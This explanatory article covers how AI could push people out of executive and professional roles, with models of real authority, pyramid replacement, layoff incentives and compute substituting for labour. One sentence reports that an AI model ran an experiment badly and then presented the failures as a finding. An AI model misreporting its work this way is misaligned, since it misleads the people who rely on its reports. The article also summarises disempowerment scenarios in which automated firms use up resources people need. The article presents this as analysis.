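# Human exclusion from executive and professional roles in AI-run institutions

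## What it means for an institution to run without people

An AI-run institution is a company, profession or public body in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make most operating decisions and do most of the skilled work, regardless of who holds the job titles. The term covers a hospital that keeps its board and medical director but uses software to read scans, plan treatments and draw up the rota. It also covers the extreme case of the "AI-only firm", which the consultancy BCG described in 2025 as a network of AI agents under an AI chief executive, with no employees. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. BCG's example was a private insurer with no underwriters or claims adjusters that halves its premiums and settles claims in minutes. No such firm existed at the time, and BCG expected human founders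 to set the first ones' missions and carry their legal responsibilities.

Human exclusion means only the loss of paid roles with responsibility in an institution. Suppose an insurer dismisses a claims adjuster because an AI agent now handles her cases. She may still own shares in the insurer through her pension, buy her car policy from it and vote for the legislators who regulate it. She may also find work elsewhere, as a carer or an electrician. Exclusion differs from unemployment, because a country could have full employment and still have banks, ministries and law firms that employ almost nobody. Much of the argument over how far exclusion will go is about what AI takes over, so it helps to distinguish the task, the role and the office.

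### Tasks, roles and offices

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as reconciling an account or drafting a lease. A role is a bundle of tasks with a salary, and it usually comes with colleagues, a history and unwritten knowledge. An office is a role with legal powers, such as a judge's power to pass sentence, a board director's power to vote on a merger, or a licensed auditor's power to certify a company's accounts. An office may involve very few tasks (some directors attend a handful of meetings a year), and a busy role may carry no legal powers.

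Most measurements of AI concern tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tally by METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by paying skilled people to complete more than a hundred software tasks and recording how long they take. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of the test, and METR warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The people it timed had as little context as a new hire, and an experienced employee would do the same work much faster. The tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.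 Agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when METR judged the work as a whole.

Roles can still lose tasks one at a time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A role can shrink this way for a long time before an employer asks whether the remaining work justifies a salary. The holder of an office, by contrast, keeps its powers even after the last task is gone.

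### The director who signs

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what the organisation decides. In such an office, different parties hold the two kinds of authority.

A bank's director of lending can have formal authority over loans while an AI system has the real authority. Every morning, the system might send her forty proposed loans, each with a recommendation and a page of reasons. She can refuse any of them, but she has perhaps ten minutes for each, has less information about the borrowers than the system does, and signs all forty on most days.

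She need not be lazy for this to happen. In Aghion and Tirole's model a superior and a subordinate each decide how much effort to put into learning about possible projects. The superior becomes fully informed with probability *E*, and then she picks the project that is best for her, worth *B*. The subordinate becomes informed with probability *e* and proposes the project he likes best. When the superior has learned nothing, she does better to accept his proposal than to choose blindly, so long as their interests overlap. The fraction *α* measures the overlap: it is the share of *B* that she can expect from his favourite project. Before she counts the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

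*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lending director informs herself about 10% of loans, the system is informed about 95%, and *α* is 0.9. The system's choice then prevails in about 86% of cases, and she can expect a payoff of roughly 0.87*B*. If she studied half the loans, her payoff would rise only to about 0.93*B*, and the extra study would take more of her time. The better the system and the closer its aims to hers, the less she gains by checking. Aghion and Tirole also list circumstances that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgent decisions. A system that produces proposals faster than anyone can read them creates both.

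Their subordinate is a person with career interests, and an AI system fits that role imperfectly. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the argument to AI and adds an outside party, the vendor. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off, but the vendor has already fixed, in training, the range of advice it will give. The buyer can change the instructions and the workflow but not that training. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared versions of one openly available model from before and after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to reverse a recommendation, even when the scenario included a legitimate business reason to do so. The scenarios were invented and involved either two options or rankings of stakeholders,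 so the study does not show how often these limits would affect decisions in a working company. The results do suggest that some of the lending director's lost authority may have gone to the vendor.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation. The lending director passes this test if she can open the file, order a second valuation and refuse without penalty, but she probably fails it if she has ten minutes per loan and a queue waiting. She is not excluded in either case, because she keeps a paid role with responsibility. An institution can therefore be AI-run even with a person in every post on its organisation chart, so counting filled posts will not detect the change.

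### Who staffs a large organisation

Real authority in large organisations moved downwards long before AI. A company's shareholders elect its board of directors and vote directly on only a few matters, such as a merger or a change to the corporate charter. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the accounts and the largest transactions. Most of its members have other jobs. The chief executive and the other officers, who head functions such as finance, law and operations, run the company and sign in its name. Aghion and Tirole observe that top executives may dominate the board and often approve the projects of the divisions beneath them with little scrutiny. Similarly, they say that a president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

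Layers of managers sit below the officers. They divide up the work, hire and appraise people, pass information upwards and carry instructions down. Licensed professionals, such as accountants, lawyers, engineers and doctors, work alongside them. Each holds a personal licence, which a professional body can take away for bad work. Juniors are at the bottom. A trainee lawyer checks contracts or a junior analyst builds spreadsheets, and a senior colleague corrects the result. Over some years, this teaches juniors to become seniors who can correct other people's work. If an AI agent does the juniors' work instead, the organisation still gets the contracts and spreadsheets but doesn't train its future seniors.

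In an institution staffed by people, the person with the title may not hold the real authority, but someone on the payroll does, such as a division head, a loan officer, or a clerk who knows the files. In an AI-run institution, authority no longer rests with an employee. Spending also shifts from wages to compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, which engineers measure in operations per second. BCG expected energy, infrastructure and compute to make up most of an AI-only firm's costs.

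### Four ties

A person can influence an institution in four ways. An employee can withhold work by striking or leaving. An owner, who may be a founder or a worker with a pension fund, receives part of the profit and usually votes on the directors. A customer can buy elsewhere. A citizen elects the government that taxes and regulates the institution or, if it is a public body, runs it.

Excluding people from jobs ends their tie to an institution as employees. Their ties as customers, owners and citizens remain in law, but it is disputed whether these would hold in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for doubt with the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas cooperate to supply it because drinkers have money to spend, and drinkers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If so, the customer's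 tie depends partly on the employee's, as does the owner's for anyone who buys shares out of a salary. Citizens can vote without having a job, but whether governments would keep heeding voters whose work they no longer needed is a separate question.

Two figures show how much now passes through these ties. Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share, the part of national income that goes to pay for work and not to the owners of capital, at about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. They put consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. The two figures should not be added together, because one measures income and the other spending. Households can spend more than labour earns because they also receive dividends, interest and government payments.

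The 60% now looks high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour statistics agency, put the labour share of output in business outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, which draws on Commerce Department data, puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Statisticians define the three shares differently, so the gap between 60% and 53% does not measure the effect of AI. The decline in the Commerce Department's measure began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s, well before AI agents existed. Economists attribute it to cheaper computing, imports, very large and profitable firms, and weaker unions. Over the past few years the fall has been steeper,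 while corporate profits have risen to a record 13.2% of domestic income, from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. A rising stock market has made up part of the loss for some workers by increasing the value of their retirement accounts, but it has not helped workers who own no shares.

### What agents can do in late 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agents on the market, includes only systems that can change things on a computer, choose their own tools and complete most tasks alone. These systems may still rely on a person for critical decisions.

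*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has a cutoff at the end of 2025, and the leading models have advanced since. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked it to build a prototype operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking the same model to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned parks and water projects for equipment sales staff, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The models' judgment remains weaker. In Epoch's October test, the best models met 65% of Epoch's standards for its staff, and one of them, GPT-6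 Astra, set up an experiment badly and then presented the resulting failures as a finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

### Where the forecasts part

Some forecasters expect AI to replace an organisation's staff, beginning with junior hires and ending with the executives. Nearly everyone would then be excluded, and the few people who kept a title would have little real authority.

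Others expect people to keep working even as economic growth stops depending on them. Wages might hold up, but labour's share of income would dwindle as output came to depend on compute.

A third group expects people to keep the roles of checking what AI produces, deciding what to do with it and answering for the results. In their view, AI would make the work itself cheap, but people who can judge it would remain scarce and well paid.

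These forecasts conflict on four points of fact:

- Can AI run a business, as opposed to completing many of the tasks inside one? Replacement up to the executives requires it, whereas a lasting role for human checkers requires that AI go on making mistakes that people can catch.
- Are professional and managerial jobs in fact going, and are the junior ones going first?
- Does the law keep people in office, and do they keep real authority there or only the right to sign?
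- Do people without jobs keep a hold on institutions as owners, customers and citizens? Someone who expects the labour share to dwindle has to answer this even if everybody who wants a job still has one.

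## The view that AI replaces staff from the bottom of an organisation to the top

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI could replace everyone in a company, from the newest recruit to the chief executive. They call this "pyramid replacement", after the shape of a typical organisation chart, with many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Their account covers medium-sized and large white-collar firms, because they think that robots lag behind office software and that small businesses have fewer clearly defined jobs to hand over. The title refers to a later problem, in which governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people whose work they no longer need.

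Proponents of this view argue that AI agents differ from earlier tools such as laptops because an agent can do a task assigned to it in plain English. Laptops helped companies' analysts get more done in the 2000s, but the companies still needed the analysts because nobody could give a laptop a task that way and wait for the result.

### Six stages

Large firms have to hire junior staff every year, because juniors are promoted or leave and older staff retire. Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce this hiring first and affect existing staff later.

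1. Companies hire fewer entry-level staff. Early agents do entry-level work far more cheaply than people but still have glitches, so firing everyone would be reckless, while doing nothing would give competitors a lead. Recruiting fewer graduates avoids both risks.
2. Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring one level up shrinks fast. Newer agents follow directions better and work longer without help. When the remaining juniors win promotion, the firm has no reason to fill their old places.
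3. The junior layers disappear and management starts to thin out. Agents now do better work when entry-level staff don't interrupt them, and most managers supervise more AI systems than people. Firms still hesitate to fire large numbers, partly out of inertia and partly because it looks bad, so some wait for a recession or a poor quarter.
4. AI does almost all the roles. It can handle every medium-length task in the company, shareholders want to see the savings in the earnings, and competitors have already made theirs.
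5. Only the top executives are left. AI does all the intellectual work, and does it better without senior managers in the loop. Drago and Laine remark in a footnote that this is a natural decision when the executives are the ones making it.
6. The company has no human employees. Its board decides that AI systems, which can follow every interaction inside and outside the firm, now manage it better than a chief executive who forgets things and sees only part of the business.

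Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative. They expect a small number of firms to reach it, although their chart's caption reads "many companies". They still hope that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge will make people better chief executives than AI for years.

On this view, AI replaces junior staff first because senior jobs contain more of the work that is hardest to automate. Tasks that need planning over long periods should take longest to automate, and AI companies find it harder to train models on work whose quality nobody can score objectively. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises a similar argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Coding models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and Amodei sees the same progression in other white-collar work, so AI may displace people according to their general ability rather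 than their profession. Drago and Laine expect replacement to progress unevenly. Software engineers are more exposed than other staff of the same seniority, and industries that sell prestige or personal relationships may keep their senior people much longer than technology companies do.

The reason for replacing people also changes with seniority. Juniors are replaced because AI is cheaper, but senior managers are replaced only if AI is so much better that their involvement makes the result worse. Current models are well short of that. None of the six that Hong tested in November 2026 met Epoch's standard for its own staff. Some forecasters expect the gap to close very soon. In the same month, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI researchers good enough to replace the best human ones would probably arrive in 2027, barring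 a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The early stages would be hard to see from outside. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. A hiring freeze would not put existing employees out of work, but it would leave more graduates looking for a first job.

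The cybersecurity specialist Daniel Miessler described the end point more bluntly, in a line that became the headline of Lichtenberg's *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (2026). He believes that companies never wanted to pay people and now, for the first time, have the means to stop. By "zero" he means no regular workers. He allows for a few "rock-star generalist managers", at least for a time, and for people who are accountable for the AI systems and improve them. This is close to Drago and Laine's fifth stage, but his dates are much earlier. He expects most companies that still have a pre-2023 structure to be in danger of failing by 2028.

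### A hundred juniors and a rival that keeps them

Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine running a large company in 2030. A new AI system completes any task 20% faster and 10% better than any of the company's juniors. It does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, which they put at a saving of at least 80%. That implies a junior costs at least $50,000 a year, so replacing 100 juniors would cut the annual cost of their work from at least $5 million to $1 million.

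Suppose two firms of the same size compete. Each sells $20 million of services a year, spends $13 million on everything except juniors, and starts with a profit of $2 million. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from Drago and Laine.) One firm replaces its juniors with AI and cuts its prices by 15%. The other keeps its staff and matches the cut to avoid losing customers.

| $ million a year | Firm that switches to AI | Rival that keeps its juniors |
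|---|---|---|
| Juniors or AI system | 1 | 5 |
| Other costs | 13 | 13 |
| Profit at the old prices | 6 | 2 |
| Profit after a 15% price cut | 3 | −1 |

The rival now loses $1 million a year, while the firm that switched earns more than it did before the price war. The rival can cover its losses from reserves for a while, keep its old prices and lose customers, or lay off its own juniors. The table leaves out the system's extra speed and quality, which would hurt the rival further. It also leaves out the cost of installing the system, which would give the rival some time.

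The result depends heavily on the share of sales each firm spends on juniors, which is a quarter in this example. If a company with the same hundred juniors had sales of $200 million and a profit of $20 million, replacing them would save only 2% of sales. A similar rival that kept its juniors could match a 2% price cut and still make $16 million. Pyramid replacement should therefore move fastest in businesses that mostly sell junior time, such as some kinds of consulting, and slowest where wages are a small part of costs.

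The pressure to remove the last few people is also weaker than the pressure to remove most of them. If the $20 million firm kept ten of its hundred juniors, it would spend $400,000 a year more than if it kept none. It might well pay that to have ten people who could become managers. But in Drago and Laine's example, keeping humans in the loop also slows the system down and makes its results worse. The case for removing everyone therefore depends on this claim about quality, because the savings in wages are not enough to make it.

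### Four pressures to adopt AI

Price is only one reason for a firm to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues list four pressures.

Companies compete on decisions as well as costs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster choices about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind. This pressure affects who holds real authority more than how many people are employed. If a bank's lending director studies every file, the bank answers its customers later than a rival that lets its system approve loans directly.

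AI is easy to copy, an advantage that human workers can't match by taking lower pay. A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, but a firm can run another copy of an AI system at any hour and in any country for the price of the compute. Ben Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, told Lichtenberg that he shared Miessler's assessment. He pointed out that hiring and firing are slow, whereas a firm can add AI workers almost instantly and drop them when the work is done. He also thought AI was so much cheaper that it wouldn't matter if its work was slightly worse.

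The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea of copying AI furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai sees filtered reports and cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but the AI version could run as thousands of copies, which would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and pass what they learned back to a central system. Google could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and set them to a thousand projects at once. This is the best argument that AI will replace people at the top, because it explains why an AI executive might do something no human executive can. Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he says he is only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

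Lighter regulation also favours AI over human staff. Employers must respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, and their workers pay income tax. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, few equivalent rules or costs applied to AI systems, so an AI system could be cheaper than a person even when it was no more efficient. Governments could remove this advantage, for example by taxing automation.

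Investment in human skill can start to fall before AI is able to do the job. Students who expect AI to take over bookkeeping have less reason to learn it, and employers who expect the same have less reason to teach it. A few years later there are fewer good bookkeepers, which makes AI the easier option. Inside a company, the same loop would connect the early stages of pyramid replacement to the later ones. A firm that stops recruiting trainees will eventually run short of home-grown managers and may use AI instead. It will also run short of people who can check the AI's work.

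### Managers first, manual workers last

Drago and Laine assume that AI reaches managers after it reaches the people they manage. Other scenarios reverse this.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), presents several versions of one story. In the first, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that they can automate their own jobs by letting the software direct the staff, even in settling conflicts. Engineers and other workers lose their jobs only afterwards. In another version, engineers lose their jobs first. Critch argues that both versions lead to the same outcome, because at each step the companies that automate more outcompete those that automate less. He then describes companies that trade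 mainly with one another and finally use up resources that people need to survive. Competition between firms does not produce that ending by itself, since it also requires governments to fail repeatedly.

A milder scenario is written as a look back from 2041, and its writer offers it as one possible path, not a prediction. Companies automate work processes rather than replacing individual staff with AI "employees". In the late 2020s, staff consult AI more and more, and managers reorganise tasks into workflows that suit automation. By the early to mid 2030s, companies use AI to advise on what to automate next, and human experts check the automated processes for errors until software can do most of the checking. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. A few years later, many companies have a human board, some human employees in tasks that suit people,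 and almost nobody in between. Manual workers keep their jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

In this scenario, human boards survive because of the law. By 2041, all but two small countries require human directors, and several jurisdictions still require a company's officers to be human, as many others did until recently. The people in these posts increasingly let AI do most of the work, so their authority is largely formal.

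Which jobs are safer depends on the order of replacement. In Drago and Laine's version, a middle manager keeps her job several years longer than her juniors, while in the 2041 version a warehouse worker outlasts his manager and takes instructions from software. Both patterns could occur within one firm, because management consists of many tasks and AI might learn to schedule a project long before it can set a company's strategy.

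### When competition leaves a firm no choice

All these accounts assume that companies that keep human staff lose to companies that don't. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, raises the strongest economic objection. He told Lichtenberg it is "trivially true" that a business would ideally need no workers, but that if no business needed workers, nobody would have money to buy the products.

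Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model to find out whether this would stop firms that could see it coming. Their industry contains *N* identical firms. Replacing a worker saves *s*, the wage *w* minus the cost of AI. The worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's product. Each layoff therefore costs the industry *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* in sales. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that made the layoff loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm that maximises its own profit automates a share of its tasks equal to

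*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*,

and never less than none or more than all of them. If the firms acted together to maximise their joint profit, each would stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The formula can be applied to Drago and Laine's junior, whose wage is $50,000 and whose replacement saves $40,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use *λ* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.3 for illustration, which makes *ℓ* $17,500. If *k* is $50,000, also an illustrative figure, each of ten competing firms automates about 77% of its tasks, whereas a monopolist stops at 45%. All ten would earn more if they all stopped at 45%, but any firm that stopped there alone would lose money. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when they all do the same. Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, including a universal basic income and agreements among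 firms, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In this example, the tax would be $15,750 a year for each job automated.

In the model, then, foresight does not prevent the job losses, which answers Imas on this point. A monopoly also gives less protection than the 45% suggests, because few companies have staff who spend half their income on their own industry's products. If staff spent only 1% of their income that way, the monopolist would automate about 79% of its tasks and each of the ten competitors about 80%.

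Falling pay could slow the process. If displaced juniors offered to work for $15,000, replacing one would save only $5,000, and many firms wouldn't bother. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic solution, because people would keep their jobs by earning little more than the machines cost. It could still keep organisations staffed at every level, and Drago and Laine's version of the view gives it too little attention.

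### Slow adopters and executives who protect their posts

Companies often fail to make changes that would be profitable. Drago and Laine list regulation, sceptical leaders or investors, high costs, unions and the absence of a recession among the things that could slow pyramid replacement. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, made a broader point early in 2026, saying that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays his remarks from The Guardian, also reported that the AI Futures Project had just moved its date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. By November the group had returned to 2027. These dates are for what AI will be able to do, and the inertia Murray described would add a further delay before society changed.

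Delay can also be sensible. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a finding that employers may resist delegating to an AI system even when it is more accurate than their staff, because staff who no longer make the decisions stop working to improve their judgment. An employer who still needs that judgment for harder cases has a reason to hold back. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports Amodei's view that companies can choose between cutting costs and doing more with the same staff, and that the market will produce both. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has also given two reasons why cheaper AI might not mean fewer people. Under the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency raises demand. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a system limits its speed, so when AI does most of a job, the part left to people can limit how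 quickly the work gets done.

Drago and Laine would reply that slow adopters only postpone the outcome. In the scenario told from 2041, companies with slow-moving leaders last for years, then go out of business in the mid and late 2030s because they can't compete on price. A new company can also start without juniors, so it never has to dismiss anyone. How long the old firms last would depend on what protects them. An established auditor, for example, has a licence, a reputation and clients who dislike changing auditors, all of which a newcomer with lower costs lacks.

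Managers have their own interest in going slowly, and there is evidence that they act on it when they can. In *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) studied 30 laws that American states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made hostile takeovers harder, so managers had less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. Because the states acted at different times, Giroud and Mueller could separate the laws' effects from other changes. In industries with little competition, wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose and operating performance dropped significantly. In competitive industries, the laws had no significant effect. Giroud and Mueller concluded that managers facing little competition used their new security to enjoy a quiet life.

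This supports the competition argument for companies with strong rivals and weakens it for the rest. A dominant firm with secure managers may keep unneeded layers of staff, perhaps for a long time. The comparison with AI is loose, however, because the laws concerned ordinary slack in the 1980s, and a saving of 80% on each junior would attract far more attention from shareholders.

Executives get credit for the savings when they automate the jobs below them, so self-interest pushes them through the first four stages and stops them at the fifth, where their own jobs are at stake. Competition does little to push owners further. A chief executive who earns $2 million in a company with sales of $1 billion costs 0.2% of sales, too little for a rival to win a price war by saving it. An AI chief executive might even cost more, so only better decisions could justify the change. Patel suggests that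 Google could find it worth spending $100 billion a year on compute for one, because each decision at the top is worth so much.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) offers a reason for owners to replace managers with AI. Owners delegate to managers because managers can respond to unforeseen events. Once a machine can compute the right response, that flexibility is less valuable, and owners can give the machine its rules directly and perhaps leave even broad oversight to it. The argument works best for decisions with known parameters, such as how much stock to buy, and worst for the decisions that take up most of a chief executive's time.

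In the automated firm Patel describes, AI workers would share one aim, which would end the problem of employees pursuing their own interests. But he expects the same problem to get worse between the company and its shareholders, because the AI executives would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. A board that cannot judge its AI chief executive's plans may prefer to keep a person in the job, even one who makes worse decisions, if it can question her and understand her answers.

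## The view that people keep working but growth no longer needs them

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with compute. Most people in this economy may still have jobs and wages, but it would grow almost as fast without them. Pyramid replacement, by contrast, ends with companies that employ nobody. Restrepo closes the paper by saying that the economy would collapse today if half the population stopped working, but that with AGI nobody would miss them. He discloses that he joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025.

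### Work that either people or compute can do

The model treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work, such as nursing, auditing and welding. For each kind, the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q* is the compute that goes into it, and *α* is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human work. Suppose *α* is 500 for auditing. A firm with three auditors and 1,000 units of compute then gets as much auditing done as a firm with five auditors.

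Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes a finite number for every kind of work, so that enough compute could replace anybody. He includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines, and gives a very high *α* to work that seems to need a human touch. He also assumes that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

Under these assumptions, people may still do some of the work. Compute used for auditing can't be used for anything else, so an economy might produce more by leaving the auditing to people. In the model, competitive markets allocate work between people and AI in the way that produces the most output, and each worker and each unit of compute earns what it adds to that output.

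### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Whether AI must eventually take up a kind of work depends on whether growth needs more of it. Restrepo calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and the value of one more unit of it stay within bounds. Otherwise, the work is a bottleneck. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, because an economy probably couldn't grow forever on a fixed supply of it. Performing concerts might be supplementary, because an economy might grow forever with a fixed number of them.

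His examples of possible bottlenecks are food and shelter, energy, infrastructure, science, logistics, policing, national security and decision making. His examples of possible supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. He says the boundary between the two will depend on what people in the future want and what problems they face.

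The word "bottleneck" can mislead. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss why people at the conference where Restrepo presented the model wanted him to rename the term. Most people who talk about AI use it for a step where the software gets stuck and needs a person, for example to supply a bank account number, but Restrepo uses it for the kinds of work that AI always ends up doing.

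### Two tasks and a hundred people

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of production and one unit of decision making. The economy has 100 people, who can do either task and supply one unit of work each. For both tasks *α* is 1, so a unit of compute replaces one person. (The example and its figures are illustrative and do not come from Restrepo.)

Without AI, 50 people produce and 50 decide, so output is 50. With 100 units of compute, the economy has 200 units of work to divide between the tasks, and output is 100. With 10,000 units of compute it has 10,100 units of work, and output is 5,050.

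| Units of compute | Output | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 0.5 | about 1% |

The wage stays at 0.5 because one more person always adds one unit of work, and a unit of output takes two units of work. A unit of compute earns 0.5 for the same reason. Between the top row and the bottom row, nobody loses a job or becomes poorer, but in the bottom row output would fall by only 1% if all 100 people stopped working.

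### Why comparative advantage does not reserve a task for people

Many economists would expect people to do better than this view implies, because of David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries gain from trade when each specializes in the work it is relatively best at, even if one is better at everything. By the same reasoning, AI should specialize in some tasks and leave the others to people.

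The economist Noah Smith makes the case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to use it for engineering and let the human doctor see the patient, even though the AI would be five times as productive in her job.

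Restrepo's conference slides, also called *We Wont Be Missed*, put the argument in Ricardo's terms, in which AI should make bread and people should make wine. He replies that the supply of bread would keep growing with compute while the supply of wine stood still, and that plenty of bread with hardly any wine is not much use. Ricardo's example shows only that at least one of the two countries will specialise, and a large enough country makes both goods.

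The two-task economy shows this if decision making is harder for AI. If *α* is 4 for decisions and still 1 for production, people have a comparative advantage in deciding. With 100 units of compute, the best arrangement is complete specialisation, in which compute does all the production, people make all the decisions, and output is 100. With 10,000 units, the same arrangement would still give an output of 100, because 100 people can make only 100 decisions. If compute also does some of the deciding, output rises to 2,080.

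All 100 people still work on decisions in that case and earn 0.8 each, 60% more than without AI. But they make fewer than 5% of the decisions. Comparative advantage determines which work people do and raises their pay, but it doesn't stop compute from also doing that work.

Smith's example holds the value of an hour of engineering fixed at $2,000. But as compute grew, engineering would become plentiful and the value of one more hour would fall, until the next unit of compute was worth more doing a doctor's work. Smith instead argues that a richer society has more demand for AI, so the cost of diverting compute to its less productive uses rises without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, *A*, because extra compute can expand every bottleneck together.

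Smith also argues that people will keep good jobs only if something limits AI that does not limit them, such as a shortage of chips. His critics often missed this condition. Horses lost their place because they competed with other uses for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. If AI competes with people for energy in the same way, its owners could bid up the price until people couldn't afford food. Smith now favours laws limiting how much energy and land data centres can use.

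### What people earn

Restrepo calls a worker's value in compute her compute-equivalent units, or CEU. This is the compute it would take to replace her in the most compute-hungry work she can do. Once AI does some of that work, her wage settles at

wage = *A* × CEU,

the output that the economy could get from the compute she saves. In the two-task economy, *A* is 0.5 and CEU is 1 in the first version, and *A* is 0.2 and CEU is 4 in the version with harder decisions.

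People who do supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than this formula gives. Suppose that *A* is 0.5 and that replacing a judge for a day takes 8 units of compute, which could otherwise produce 4 units of output. If people value an extra day of judging at 3, the compute is worth more elsewhere, and the judge keeps the work at a wage of 3. If they came to value it at more than 4, it would be worth having AI do some of the judging. Supplementary work can therefore offer steady employment, but the value of the compute needed to replace a worker limits the pay.

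With every wage at or below *A* × CEU, labour income cannot grow with output, and the labour share tends to zero as compute expands. How long this would take is unclear. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, that the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, and that they might one day reach 10<sup>54</sup>. All computers together would then currently match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, compute would have to grow by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Only then would the model imply a labour share of at most 50%. The share could fall much sooner, because AI may need far less compute than a brain for the same work.

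Restrepo also shows that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. Suppose some workers, representative of all skills, moved to a zone where nobody used AI and worked as people did before. They would earn the old wages there. If they could produce more in the zone than they add outside it, moving them would raise total output, which contradicts the assumption that markets are efficient. The guarantee applies only to total wages, so some people can lose a great deal while others gain more.

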